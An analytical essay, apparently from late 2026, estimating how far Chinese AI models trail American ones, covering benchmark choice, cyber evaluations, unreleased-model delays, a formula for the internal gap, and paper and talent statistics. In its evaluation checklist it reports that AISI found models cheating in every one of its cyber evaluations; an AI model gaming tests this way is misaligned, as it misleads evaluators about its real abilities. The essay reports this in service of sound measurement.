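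The range of four to seven months is thus two results for one model on two kinds of task. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that gets stuck may lack either the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going. That second uncertainty doesn't matter much when comparing countries, since a model that can't keep a long plan going is still behind.

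AISI's comparison with the past is weaker. The earlier lag of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, and AISI hasn't published the details of those tests. The two new comparisons only cover models up to February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that its results don't predict how soon open models will match them. So the backward-looking gap had narrowed, but the forward-looking gap may have grown.

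The number of tokens a model may use can affect its test results more than the choice of model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests by the firm Lyptus Research, which uses the same task-length measure as Mozilla. GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this length doubles every 5.7 months, so five times the tokens gave the same gain as about ten months of progress. Comparing an American model on the large budget with a Chinese one on the small budget could therefore make the American model look most of a year ahead, even if the two were equal.

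AISI gave the models equal token budgets and checked whether a larger budget would change the result. With 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same closed models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, for example by tuning the software around them. This probably lowered the Chinese models' results a little.

### Kimi K3 and the parity headlines

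Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding (building web pages) on the site Arena. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world with 57 points, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Fable 5 with 60. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3.

scaling01 calculated K3's lag in two ways. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so it was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, or 2.9 months by trend line. On a preliminary ECI of 155.5 it fell between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, and it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Epoch AI's later and higher score for K3 hardly changes this, because K3 was still below GPT-5.4 Pro. The model, the day and the method of counting months were the same in both calculations, and the choice of index alone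 accounts for about three and a half months.

Artificial Analysis computes its index as a weighted average and chooses the weights itself. At the time, by scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the weight. The index doesn't adjust for how hard each test is, whereas the ECI estimates difficulty from the data. The index is therefore a fair guide to everyday usefulness, which is what scaling01 recommends it for, while the ECI is a better guide to general ability. People who claim that a country is ahead "in AI" nearly always mean general ability.

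Moonshot's own results made K3 look better than either index did. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, long documents or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

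Cyberattacks were another weak spot for K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the release, reports results from two tests. ExploitBench asks models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, better than GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

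These results are preliminary, and the two institutes didn't convert them into a gap in months. K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so the comparison is with something stronger than ordinary customers could buy. That seems right for comparing countries, since a government could presumably have the safeguards removed.

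K3 had therefore roughly caught up in coding but was months behind in mathematics and hacking. The claim that the gap had been "erased" was accurate for the benchmarks in the headlines.

Stanford's 2.7% also comes from Arena. Visitors to the site see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into chess-style ratings. According to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, was 2.7% lower, which is about 40 points. By the usual chess formula, a 40-point lead means winning about 56 votes in 100.

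The percentage means nothing, because a chess-style rating has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. Even the 56 votes in 100 are a poor guide to how many months separate the models, since many visitors ask questions that both models answer well, and a better model can't win by much on those. The digest also reports that DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 0.4% in February 2025. By Stanford's own measure, the gap grew almost sevenfold over the following year, although headlines said it had closed.

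### The figures from autumn 2026

Four figures for the gap circulated between October and December 2026, and they seem to contradict each other until one traces them back to the evaluators.

The smallest figure for the gap is 3%, which the state newspaper China Daily called the lowest on record in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (October 9, 2026). It is probably the Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from the last section, which is a score difference on one benchmark and has the same faults as Stanford's figure.

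In August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both had 60 points on the Artificial Analysis index, three fewer than Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November the gap had grown to 18 points, and the top Chinese model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. It would be odd if that model were 13 points worse than its predecessor, so most of the drop must come from a change in the tests. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, on which models had stopped improving, added a private test of office work, and put more weight on held-out questions "to prevent gaming".

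The new version is probably the better measure. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging models from every period by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. But some of the wider gap may already have existed in August, when the old tests were too easy or too familiar to reveal it. To find out how much, someone would have to run the old models on the new tests and recompute the lag for each month.

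The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, published in late November, is a projection of how far Chinese models might fall behind if export controls and defenses against distillation hold them back, and no evaluator has measured it.

The remaining figure is Barry's six to seven months, from Epoch AI. It is the only one of the four that an evaluator measured in months, but it covers only cyber skills. It is for GLM-5.3, the same model that was three points from the top on Artificial Analysis's old index. For general ability, the ECI comparison of September 1 is still the most useful starting point. CAISI's figure is for a model released in April, but if an eight-month lag held until September, a secret three-month Chinese lead would require hidden models eleven months ahead of the public ones instead of nine.

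### A checklist for any new estimate

The order matters, because careful work on the later points can't rescue a test whose questions have leaked.

1. **Held-out tests.** Find out who has seen the questions, and how much of the total score the secret ones account for. If only the American company has seen them, the gap will look too long. If the questions are public, it will probably look too short.
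2. **One evaluator.** The same people should have tested both countries' models with the same software. CAISI says that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', so setting CAISI's score for a Chinese model beside a company's own score for an American one would add a gap that isn't there. Treat a developer's self-reported scores as the most favorable case for that developer.
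3. **Equal token budgets.** Look for the limit per task and whether it was the same for both sides. It's better still if the evaluator repeated the comparison with a much larger limit, as AISI did, because a model that does well on a small budget may gain less from a large one.
4. **Full elicitation.** Elicitation is the work of getting a model to do its best, for example by choosing its highest reasoning setting, giving it suitable tools and removing refusals. An evaluator who does this for one side only will mismeasure the gap. With open models, also check who hosted them and whether anyone reproduced the developer's scores on that setup. It helps if the evaluator read the transcripts, too, since AISI found models cheating in every one of its own cyber evaluations.
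5. **Several domains.** Ask for the results field by field, including mathematics, hacking and long tasks, where Chinese models have lagged most. If the lag is two months in one field and eight in another, report both, and use the one that fits the claim under test.

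## Adding the time models spend unreleased

All the gaps measured so far run from one release date to another. They leave out the time during which a country's developers had a capability and nobody outside could use it. Suppose American developers first reach some level of capability on date A and release a model at that level a months later, while Chinese developers first reach the same level on date C and release a model c months later. The public gap is (C + c) − (A + a) and the internal gap is C − A, so

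internal gap = public gap + a − c

The hidden lead is the internal gap minus the public gap, which is a − c, the leader's release delay minus the follower's.

Only the difference between the two countries' release delays matters. If companies in both countries hold their models for six months, the public gap is accurate. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, the American lead is two months longer than it looks. If Chinese companies wait longer than American ones, China is closer than it looks. A strong unreleased model in one country therefore doesn't show a hidden lead without evidence of how long companies in the other country wait.

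In the formula, a country's delay runs from when one of its companies first reaches a level to when one of them first releases a model at that level. Anthropic took fifteen weeks, from February 24 to June 9, 2026, to go from staff use of Claude Mythos Preview to general sale of a model in its class. But on April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI judged about as good at finding security flaws. On that skill, the American delay ended at most 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. By Epoch AI's cyber index, which put GPT-5.5 well behind, the delay would be longer. It may also have started earlier, at OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported on April 7 that OpenAI was already finalizing a similar model, which it meant to give only to a small set of companies.

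### Documented delays

The best-documented cases are all American.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1-preview | November 2023, project under way | September 12, 2024 | About 10 months |
| o3 | December 20, 2024, announcement | April 16, 2025 | 3.8 months |
| Mythos class | February 24, 2026, staff use | June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 | 3.5 months |
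| GPT-6 Astra | August 14, 2026, press report | September 3, 2026 | At least 20 days |

These delays are hard to compare, because the clock starts at a different point in a model's life in nearly every row.

OpenAI stated in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it had been testing and improving the model ever since. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, that it was pretraining that ended about seven months before the release. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, using human feedback among other things, to answer questions and follow instructions. The GPT-4 of August 2022 was therefore a raw model, and OpenAI would have had trouble using it the way its customers used the finished one in March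 2023. OpenAI probably had GPT-4's full abilities for less than seven months before releasing it.

The ten-month figure for o1 is less reliable. Buck and Anders count from November 2023, when an OpenAI project called Q* already existed, to the release of o1-preview. An early prototype is unlikely to have been as good as the released model. The figure is better evidence of how long OpenAI kept quiet about training models to reason at length before answering than of how long it had a model as capable as o1-preview.

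The internal gap depends heavily on how long OpenAI held o1-preview before releasing it. *How far behind are open models?* uses the 4.3 months between o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 as its example of a clean measurement. If OpenAI had reached o1-preview's level the full ten months before release, the internal gap was 14.3 months, minus however long DeepSeek held R1. If OpenAI had reached it only three months before, the gap was 7.3 months, again minus DeepSeek's delay. Both figures are compatible with what outsiders know.

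o3 has the firmest dates, which come from Epoch AI's table of models. The 3.8 months are a minimum if the December model was as good as the one OpenAI released in April, since OpenAI must have had it for some time before announcing it. Counted from the announcement, the 9.4 months that Chinese companies took to pass o3 become 13.2. Epoch AI dates its seven-month average by release, so the extra 3.8 months don't appear in it. They weren't secret, because OpenAI had published o3's scores in December, but anyone who compares only released models will miss them.

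The start date for Mythos Preview is also uncertain. Anthropic gave its staff "the first early version" on February 24, after a 24-hour internal review to check that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and Anthropic's published test results come mostly from the final one. The February version may have been weaker, so scaling01 dated the model from its announcement on April 7, which gives a forward-looking gap of 11 months. Counting from February 24 gives 12.4 months, before subtracting any Chinese delay.

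The end date is better supported, at least for general ability. Fable 5's ECI of 160 is within a point of the estimate for Mythos Preview, so by June 9 the public had a model of about the same strength. But Anthropic built Fable 5 to pass high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and frontier AI development to the weaker Opus 4.8. It performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks, so its release didn't end the delay for them.

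GPT-6 Astra has no single release date. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3, describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported the same day that access would start with businesses only. For measuring a gap, the useful date is when outside testers can first run the model, even if ordinary customers can't yet. The start of the unreleased period is also unclear. Axios reported on August 14 that OpenAI was slowing the release, but scaling01 had guessed in July that GPT-6 had finished training, which would make the delay about seven weeks.

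### Are these delays typical?

The five cases are probably not a fair sample, because people tend to write about models that companies held back for an unusually long time. Buck and Anders think that companies now release most models fairly quickly after training and testing them, because rivals are too close behind for anyone to hold back a leading model for seven months. If they are right, the table's average would overstate the delay for an ordinary American release.

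But the table also leaves out models that are still unreleased, and some of their delays may turn out to be the longest. The reasons for delay have changed too. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that Mythos Preview was the first major language model since GPT-2, in 2019, whose general release a company delayed for fear of disrupting society. OpenAI spent the seven months before GPT-4's release testing and improving a model it already intended to release. When companies hold models back because they are dangerous, the delays will tend to be longest for the strongest models, which set the frontier.

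Companies have also begun to test models before letting their own staff use them. Anthropic first did this with Mythos Preview. For Astra, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation (a check on whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended) that the model must pass before internal use. First staff use is still the best date from which to count unreleased time, because it shows that the model was good enough to work with. But as these checks get longer, the gap between a company having a capability and its staff first using it will grow.

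The US government has caused delays too. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*, written later that month, adds that the government was restricting the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, so that restriction can't have lasted long. The order to Anthropic is harder to classify, but it shouldn't count as a release delay in the formula, because Fable 5 was already on sale and American testers could still use it after foreign users lost access.

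### The unreleased models of late 2026

In autumn 2026, American companies began to hold back more than single models. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns. Two months later, Mills reported on models "far more powerful" than the public ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Mills also reported that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only and whether to continue training new ones, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems.

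The proofs are better evidence than the employees' descriptions because outsiders can check them. But they show ability in mathematics, and a company can train a research model to be extremely good at proofs without making it much better at anything else. Without test scores, nobody can convert "far more powerful" into months. Neither company disputed the report's basic point in the replies that Daily Sabah quotes. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI's said new safety requirements could slow releases.

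On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the release of models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a slightly narrower pause, on "some" frontier models, until the company was better at detecting and preventing misuse. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January.

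These two decisions affect the internal gap differently. The pause on releases adds a day to the American release delay for every day it lasts, unless another American company releases an equally strong model in the meantime. This makes the American lead look smaller but doesn't reduce it. The pretraining delay slows Anthropic's development, so if Anthropic is the American leader, it shortens the real lead by up to six weeks. In both cases, an outsider watching release dates would see a period with no new Anthropic models.

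The September 1 gap of 5.9 months runs from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March, so the delay to add to it is the time between an American company first reaching that level, probably in the winter of 2025–26, and that release. scaling01 notes that the internal dates of most models are unknown, and that seems to include GPT-5.4 Pro's. Adding the late-2026 delays to this gap would be a mistake, because the models that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding in November belong to a later and higher level. Those models matter for the forward-looking gap, and they will enter the backward-looking one when a Chinese company matches them.

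A model that is never released has no release date from which to calculate a delay. Anthropic's internal Model 2 is the clearest example. Its level of capability can still have a delay, which ends when any American company releases an equally strong model. Identifying that date requires running both models on the same tests, and only Anthropic can run Model 2. Outsiders can therefore make only a conditional estimate. Axios reported on Model 2 on August 14, so if no public American model had matched it by December 5, America's delay at that level was at least 3.7 months and still growing.

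New rules could shorten the delays before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legal speed limits on self-improvement. Business Today reported that one of them would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. That wait would slow research without bringing any release forward. Two days later, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) suggested an amendment requiring the model to be publicly available for at least 90 days before the company could use it to build a successor. A company could then keep its best model private only by not using it to build the next one, which would be a serious disadvantage. AI Futures Notes had argued in June that companies shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use.

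### How long Chinese companies wait

There is much less evidence about Chinese companies. An article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, says there is evidence that they tend to rush their models out, while Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their most capable ones for months. scaling01 thinks American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add another month to the gap. Both claims are impressions rather than measurements, but they fit the companies' incentives. Buck and Anders argue that a company confident of its lead feels less pressure to release. Chinese companies are behind and compete hard with one another for users and attention, so they have good reason to release models quickly.

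Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to go through a security assessment and register with the authorities before they offer the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A company might therefore finish a model some time before it can launch it at home. The rules don't cover models a company never offers to the public, so registration would not reveal a hidden one. It isn't clear how many weeks registration adds for a flagship model, and the process may be easier for a big company that already has a registered chatbot than for a newcomer.

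A closed model still counts as released if anyone can pay to use it. Chinese companies keep some of their flagship models closed in this way, and people sometimes take this as a sign that they are hiding something. Alibaba, for example, announced Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and sold access to it without publishing the weights. Epoch AI tested the model, and it scored 145.3 on the ECI, the same as an open-weight Qwen3 model that Alibaba had released two months earlier. The range around the closed model's score is wide, from 139.8 to 153.2, so it could have been several points better, but there is no sign that it was much stronger than the open one.

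An analyst who counts only open-weight models will miss any closed Chinese model that is ahead of them, and so make China look further behind than it is. Including closed models when measuring the public gap corrects this. Also adding a Chinese release delay for those models would count their lead twice.

A model that a state laboratory never meant to release would have no release date, like Model 2, and its delay can't be estimated from the record of company launches.

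### Working out the internal gap

The public gap averages seven months. If American developers hold a capability for three months before release and Chinese developers hold it for one, the hidden lead adds two months, making the internal gap nine months. Neither delay is known exactly, so it's better to use a range for each.

| American delay | Chinese delay | Hidden lead | Internal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
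| 3 months | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 | 7 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | −2 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 0 | 6 months | 13 months |

The American range, one to six months, comes from the documented cases. One month allows for ordinary models that companies ship soon after testing. The upper limit of six months is lower than the figures for GPT-4 and o1 because both figures include time before the model was usable. The Chinese range, zero to three months, is mostly guesswork. Zero applies to a company that releases a model as soon as it works, and three months allows for registration, testing and some deliberate delay.

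The extremes of 5 and 13 months are unlikely, since each occurs only if both delays are at the far ends of their ranges. If every value within a range is equally likely and the two delays are unrelated, there is an 80% chance that the internal gap is between 6.7 and 11.3 months, and about a 13% chance that the hidden lead is negative, meaning that China is closer than it looks. Equal likelihood is a crude assumption, and the calculation also treats the public gap of seven months as exact, although the last two sections gave good reasons to think it could be off by a month or more either way. Starting from the September 1 figure of 5.9 months instead would lower every figure in the last column by 1.1 months.

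Most of the uncertainty comes from the American range, which is five months wide, while the Chinese range is three. Better evidence about when American companies first had their models would therefore narrow the result more than the same evidence about Chinese companies. It should also be easier to get, since American companies publish system cards and risk reports, and their staff talk to reporters.

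### Two outside estimates

The ChinaTalk author made a similar correction and got a similar result. Epoch AI dates models by release, which the author says probably understates the American lead, so the author adds two months to a public gap of six to seven months, giving an internal gap of roughly eight to nine. The two months are a personal estimate based on much the same public facts as the calculation above, so the agreement between the two results is weak confirmation.

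Buck and Anders estimated that working at a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, and seeing its private information, would be about as useful to a safety researcher as knowing now everything they would know 2.5 months later. They say this is close to the median view of the company staff they asked, though they didn't run a proper survey.

The 2.5-month estimate isn't a good measure of the American release delay because it covers insider information in general, much of which has little to do with how capable the models are. Buck and Anders think the most important things insiders know are how companies train models to behave well and how the organizations work. They doubted that staff were learning about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, because companies were releasing models so quickly. The estimate also depends on what the person knows beforehand. The researcher in this case already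 talks to company staff all the time and hears the rumors, so an ordinary outsider would learn more from the same job. And an employee sees one company's secrets, while a country's release delay depends on whichever company is furthest ahead.

They wrote this while Mythos Preview was still restricted, and predicted that competitive pressure would shrink the insiders' advantage for a while. They said it could grow again if one company pulled ahead, for instance by using its own AI to speed up its research, because that company would feel less need to release. By late 2026, companies were holding back models again, though mainly because of safety concerns. An estimate of 2.5 months for the American delay is probably too low for the winter of 2026–27.

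The formula also gives the delay needed for a Chinese developer to have been secretly three months ahead on September 1. The public gap that day was 5.9 months in America's favor and the internal gap would have to be −3, so the Chinese delay would have to be 8.9 months longer than the American one. If American companies hold models for about three months, the hidden Chinese model would have to be about 12 months ahead of the best Chinese model on general release. Across the whole American range of one to six months, it would have to be 10 to 15 months ahead. The longest delay in the American record is o1's ten months, counted from the first sign of the project.

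## Reading papers, talent flows and national rankings

A Chinese developer with a model 10 to 15 months ahead of anything on sale in China would need good researchers, and probably some methods outsiders haven't seen. People who suspect such a lead often point to China's papers, patents and researchers, and China does rank first in several of these counts. But the counts are published late, and a country can lead in most of them without having the best model.

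### How late papers arrive

AI researchers normally post a result online as a preprint before sending it to a conference or journal for expert review. DeepMind posted its paper on Chinchilla, a language model, on March 29, 2022, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, published it eight months later, in December, according to Papernotes' *Chinchilla*. Journals often take longer. Specialists read the preprint, but people who compile national statistics mostly wait for the published version.

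National counts of AI papers can be years out of date. Someone who looks up China's share in December 2026 will probably turn to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), whose paper and patent data end in 2024. By then, even the newest papers it counts will be two to three years old, and the experiments will be older. At 14 points a year, the public frontier will have risen by at least 28 points on Epoch AI's index since those papers came out, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Patents take even longer to appear, since most patent offices publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it.

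A recent preprint is more useful, but it only gives a latest possible date for the result, which its authors may have had long before they posted it.

### Results that companies hold back

In spring 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models. According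 to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the company had also held back work in which Google's models did poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

The embargo covered only some papers, and the scientists were anonymous. Citation data point the same way, though less clearly than they seem to. Stanford HAI credits companies with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 and only six of the top 100 from 2024. But Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must leave out papers that companies wrote with universities. Some of the drop may just be a shift to joint work.

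Withheld papers, like withheld models, distort a comparison between countries only if one country withholds more than the other. Chinese companies still publish technical reports on their main models, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro. If American companies have cut back on publishing and Chinese companies haven't, anyone who judges by papers will think China is closer to the United States than it is.

### Chinchilla, a result that several companies had

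A developer with a fixed amount of training compute has to choose between a bigger model and more training text. Compute C is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, so if the best number of parameters grows as C<sup>a</sup>, the best number of tokens grows as C<sup>1−a</sup>. OpenAI estimated a at 0.73 in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper put it at 0.5.

With ten times the compute, OpenAI's rule gives a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's rule increases both model size and training text 3.2 times. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, beat the company's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used about the same compute. Anyone who knew DeepMind's rule could therefore train a better model on the same chips.

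People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the result before DeepMind published it, according to Buck and Anders, who don't say how long before. Outsiders had little evidence of this. *Is the scaling race finally on?*, a forum post written a week after the preprint, argued that the result explained why nobody had gone far beyond the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 in the past year. But Gopher already had well over GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, and the largest models had more than 500 billion, so the companies' choices of model size were an ambiguous clue at best.

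The case suggests that a secret about training methods doesn't stay with one company for long. But there is a selection problem. Outsiders know about this secret only because DeepMind published it, and a method that one company found and nobody rediscovered would leave no such record. Buck and Anders have heard that while OpenAI was keeping quiet about its reasoning models, it wrongly assumed the other companies knew the method, so a company can apparently have a lead without realizing it.

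None of this shows what Chinese companies knew, but people do carry methods across borders. *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China*, in Mint, reported that ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former Google vice president who helped develop Gemini, and that Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. *归国者*, in The Business Times, reported that Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. People in such jobs probably know some unpublished methods, at least as of the day they left.

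### When silence is evidence

The most famous inference from missing papers is Georgy Flerov's. Flerov was a Soviet physicist who helped discover spontaneous fission, in which uranium nuclei split without being hit by anything, in 1940. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend building a Soviet one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

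He was right, but the Soviet government already had better evidence. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, its intelligence services had reported the British and American effort shortly after June 1941. The Wilson Center says Stalin started a small program in late 1942 or early 1943, prodded by both his scientists and intelligence reports.

Flerov's inference was strong because a whole subject had vanished, which is hard to explain without secrecy. A single missing reply is much weaker evidence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, discusses the claim that the Soviets became convinced a bomb was under way partly because no American responded to the Soviet fission paper. It points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler in August 1939 gave Americans a pretty good reason not to respond.

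To use Flerov's reasoning in AI, an analyst needs groups that published regularly and then stopped at about the same time. American companies are poor candidates because they routinely withhold so much. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 came out without their training code. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all stopped writing technical reports within a few months while still hiring researchers, that would look more like the silence Flerov noticed in 1942. Even then, ordinary commercial secrecy would be at least as likely an explanation as a state project.

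Silence often has duller causes:

- Researchers change jobs. Google reassigned most of the original authors of the papers on AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, within about a year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. An analyst who noticed fewer papers from them might wrongly suspect a secret biology program.
- Databases lose track of authors. The American share of AI papers fell by three percentage points in 2024, but in the same year the share with no known country rose to 39.3%. The American share of citations hardly moved, so much of the fall is probably missing data.
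- People stay at home. Chinese authorities have advised top AI experts since early 2025 not to travel to the United States, as The Business Times notes, which could thin out Chinese attendance at American conferences.

A normal flow of papers doesn't prove that nothing is hidden. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result for some time, and no outsider inferred it from a gap in the literature.

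### Military papers

A published military paper shows who worked on a problem, with what tools, and by what date. In June 2024, for example, researchers including some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on a small open-weight model from the American company Meta. So at least one military group thought a foreign model was a good starting point. The paper doesn't show whether any unit uses ChatBIT, or whether another group had something better that it wasn't allowed to write about.

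Authors have reasons to make their results look good, so a military paper can overstate what an army has as well as understate it. Contracts are usually better evidence of what an army uses. Outsiders know which companies' models the Pentagon wanted on its classified networks because of announced deals and its public quarrel with Anthropic.

Government institutions produced 25.1% of Chinese AI papers in 2024, more than Chinese companies did. That category presumably includes civilian bodies such as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so the figure is not a measure of military research.

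### What the national counts include

Stanford HAI's report credits a paper once to every country with an author on it and counts only English-language papers. Counted this way, China had 17.8% of the world's AI papers in 2024 and the United States had 7.3%. Journalists sometimes print other numbers. The Next Web (2026), summarizing the report, gave China 23.2% of papers and 69.7% of patents instead of the report's 17.8% and 74.2%.

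Among the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, 46 had an American author and 41 had a Chinese one, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021. Stanford counts Hong Kong's 15 papers separately. Adding them to China's would give a total between 41 and 56, depending on how many papers the two share, so China may already be ahead on this measure, although Stanford ranks the United States first.

China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12.1%, but American patents received 51.9% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents. About 44% of Chinese AI patents still had no citations ten years after publication, compared with 19% of American ones. Citations are also a rough measure of quality, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country.

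The count of notable models is more relevant to who is ahead. In 2025 the United States had 50 and China had 30. Epoch AI selects the models by hand for advancing the state of the art, being historically significant or being highly cited, and each counts equally. Britain had one, although Google DeepMind is based in London and Google had 12.

America's clearest lead is in investment. The Next Web put investment in California alone at $218 billion, more than three quarters of the US total. But Qian estimates that Chinese AI companies pay researchers about an eighth of what American ones pay, so the gap in people hired is much smaller than the gap in money. Lower wages don't make chips cheaper, though.

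### Counting researchers

Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) says that the United States has the most AI researchers and developers "by far". The full report gives figures of 220,520 for the United States and 50,460 for India. But Zeki, the company that supplied the data, only identifies talent outside China, so the figures can't show whether the United States has more researchers than China.

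Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) includes China. It covers people with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Carnegie's researchers could trace the full education of 10,280 out of 25,677, according to Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* (2026). Of these, 40.6% worked in China and 34.2% in the United States. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the 2022 figures as 27.1% for China and 46.4% for the United States.

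The study led to seemingly contradictory headlines. The share of Chinese graduates who work in the United States fell from 31.8% to 21.2%, but IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* cites the lead author, Damien Ma, as saying that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen. Both are right if Ma meant their share of the sampled researchers in the United States, which rose from about 32% in 2022 to about 36% in 2025 by the study's figures. China now trains so many researchers that the United States employs a smaller share of them but still depends on them more.

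The companies' new secrecy also affects these figures. Among the institutions with the most NeurIPS authors, Google fell from first place in 2022 to seventh in 2025, and Microsoft and Meta dropped out of the top ten. Submissions for the 2025 conference closed in May, a few weeks after the news about DeepMind's embargo. Some of the apparent shift of talent toward China may therefore be due to American researchers who still have the same jobs but publish less.

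*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) is still the best evidence on researchers who had already settled there. It followed 100 of them from 2019, drawn from the 675 people who wrote 175 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers, and found that 87 had stayed. Ten of the 13 who left went to Chinese institutions. The Economist got a less reassuring result for America by looking at Chinese researchers with foreign graduate degrees at the 2019 and 2025 conferences. According to The Business Times, 12% of the 2019 group had returned to China, compared with 28% of the 2025 group. The Economist's samples include recent graduates, who seem more willing to leave.

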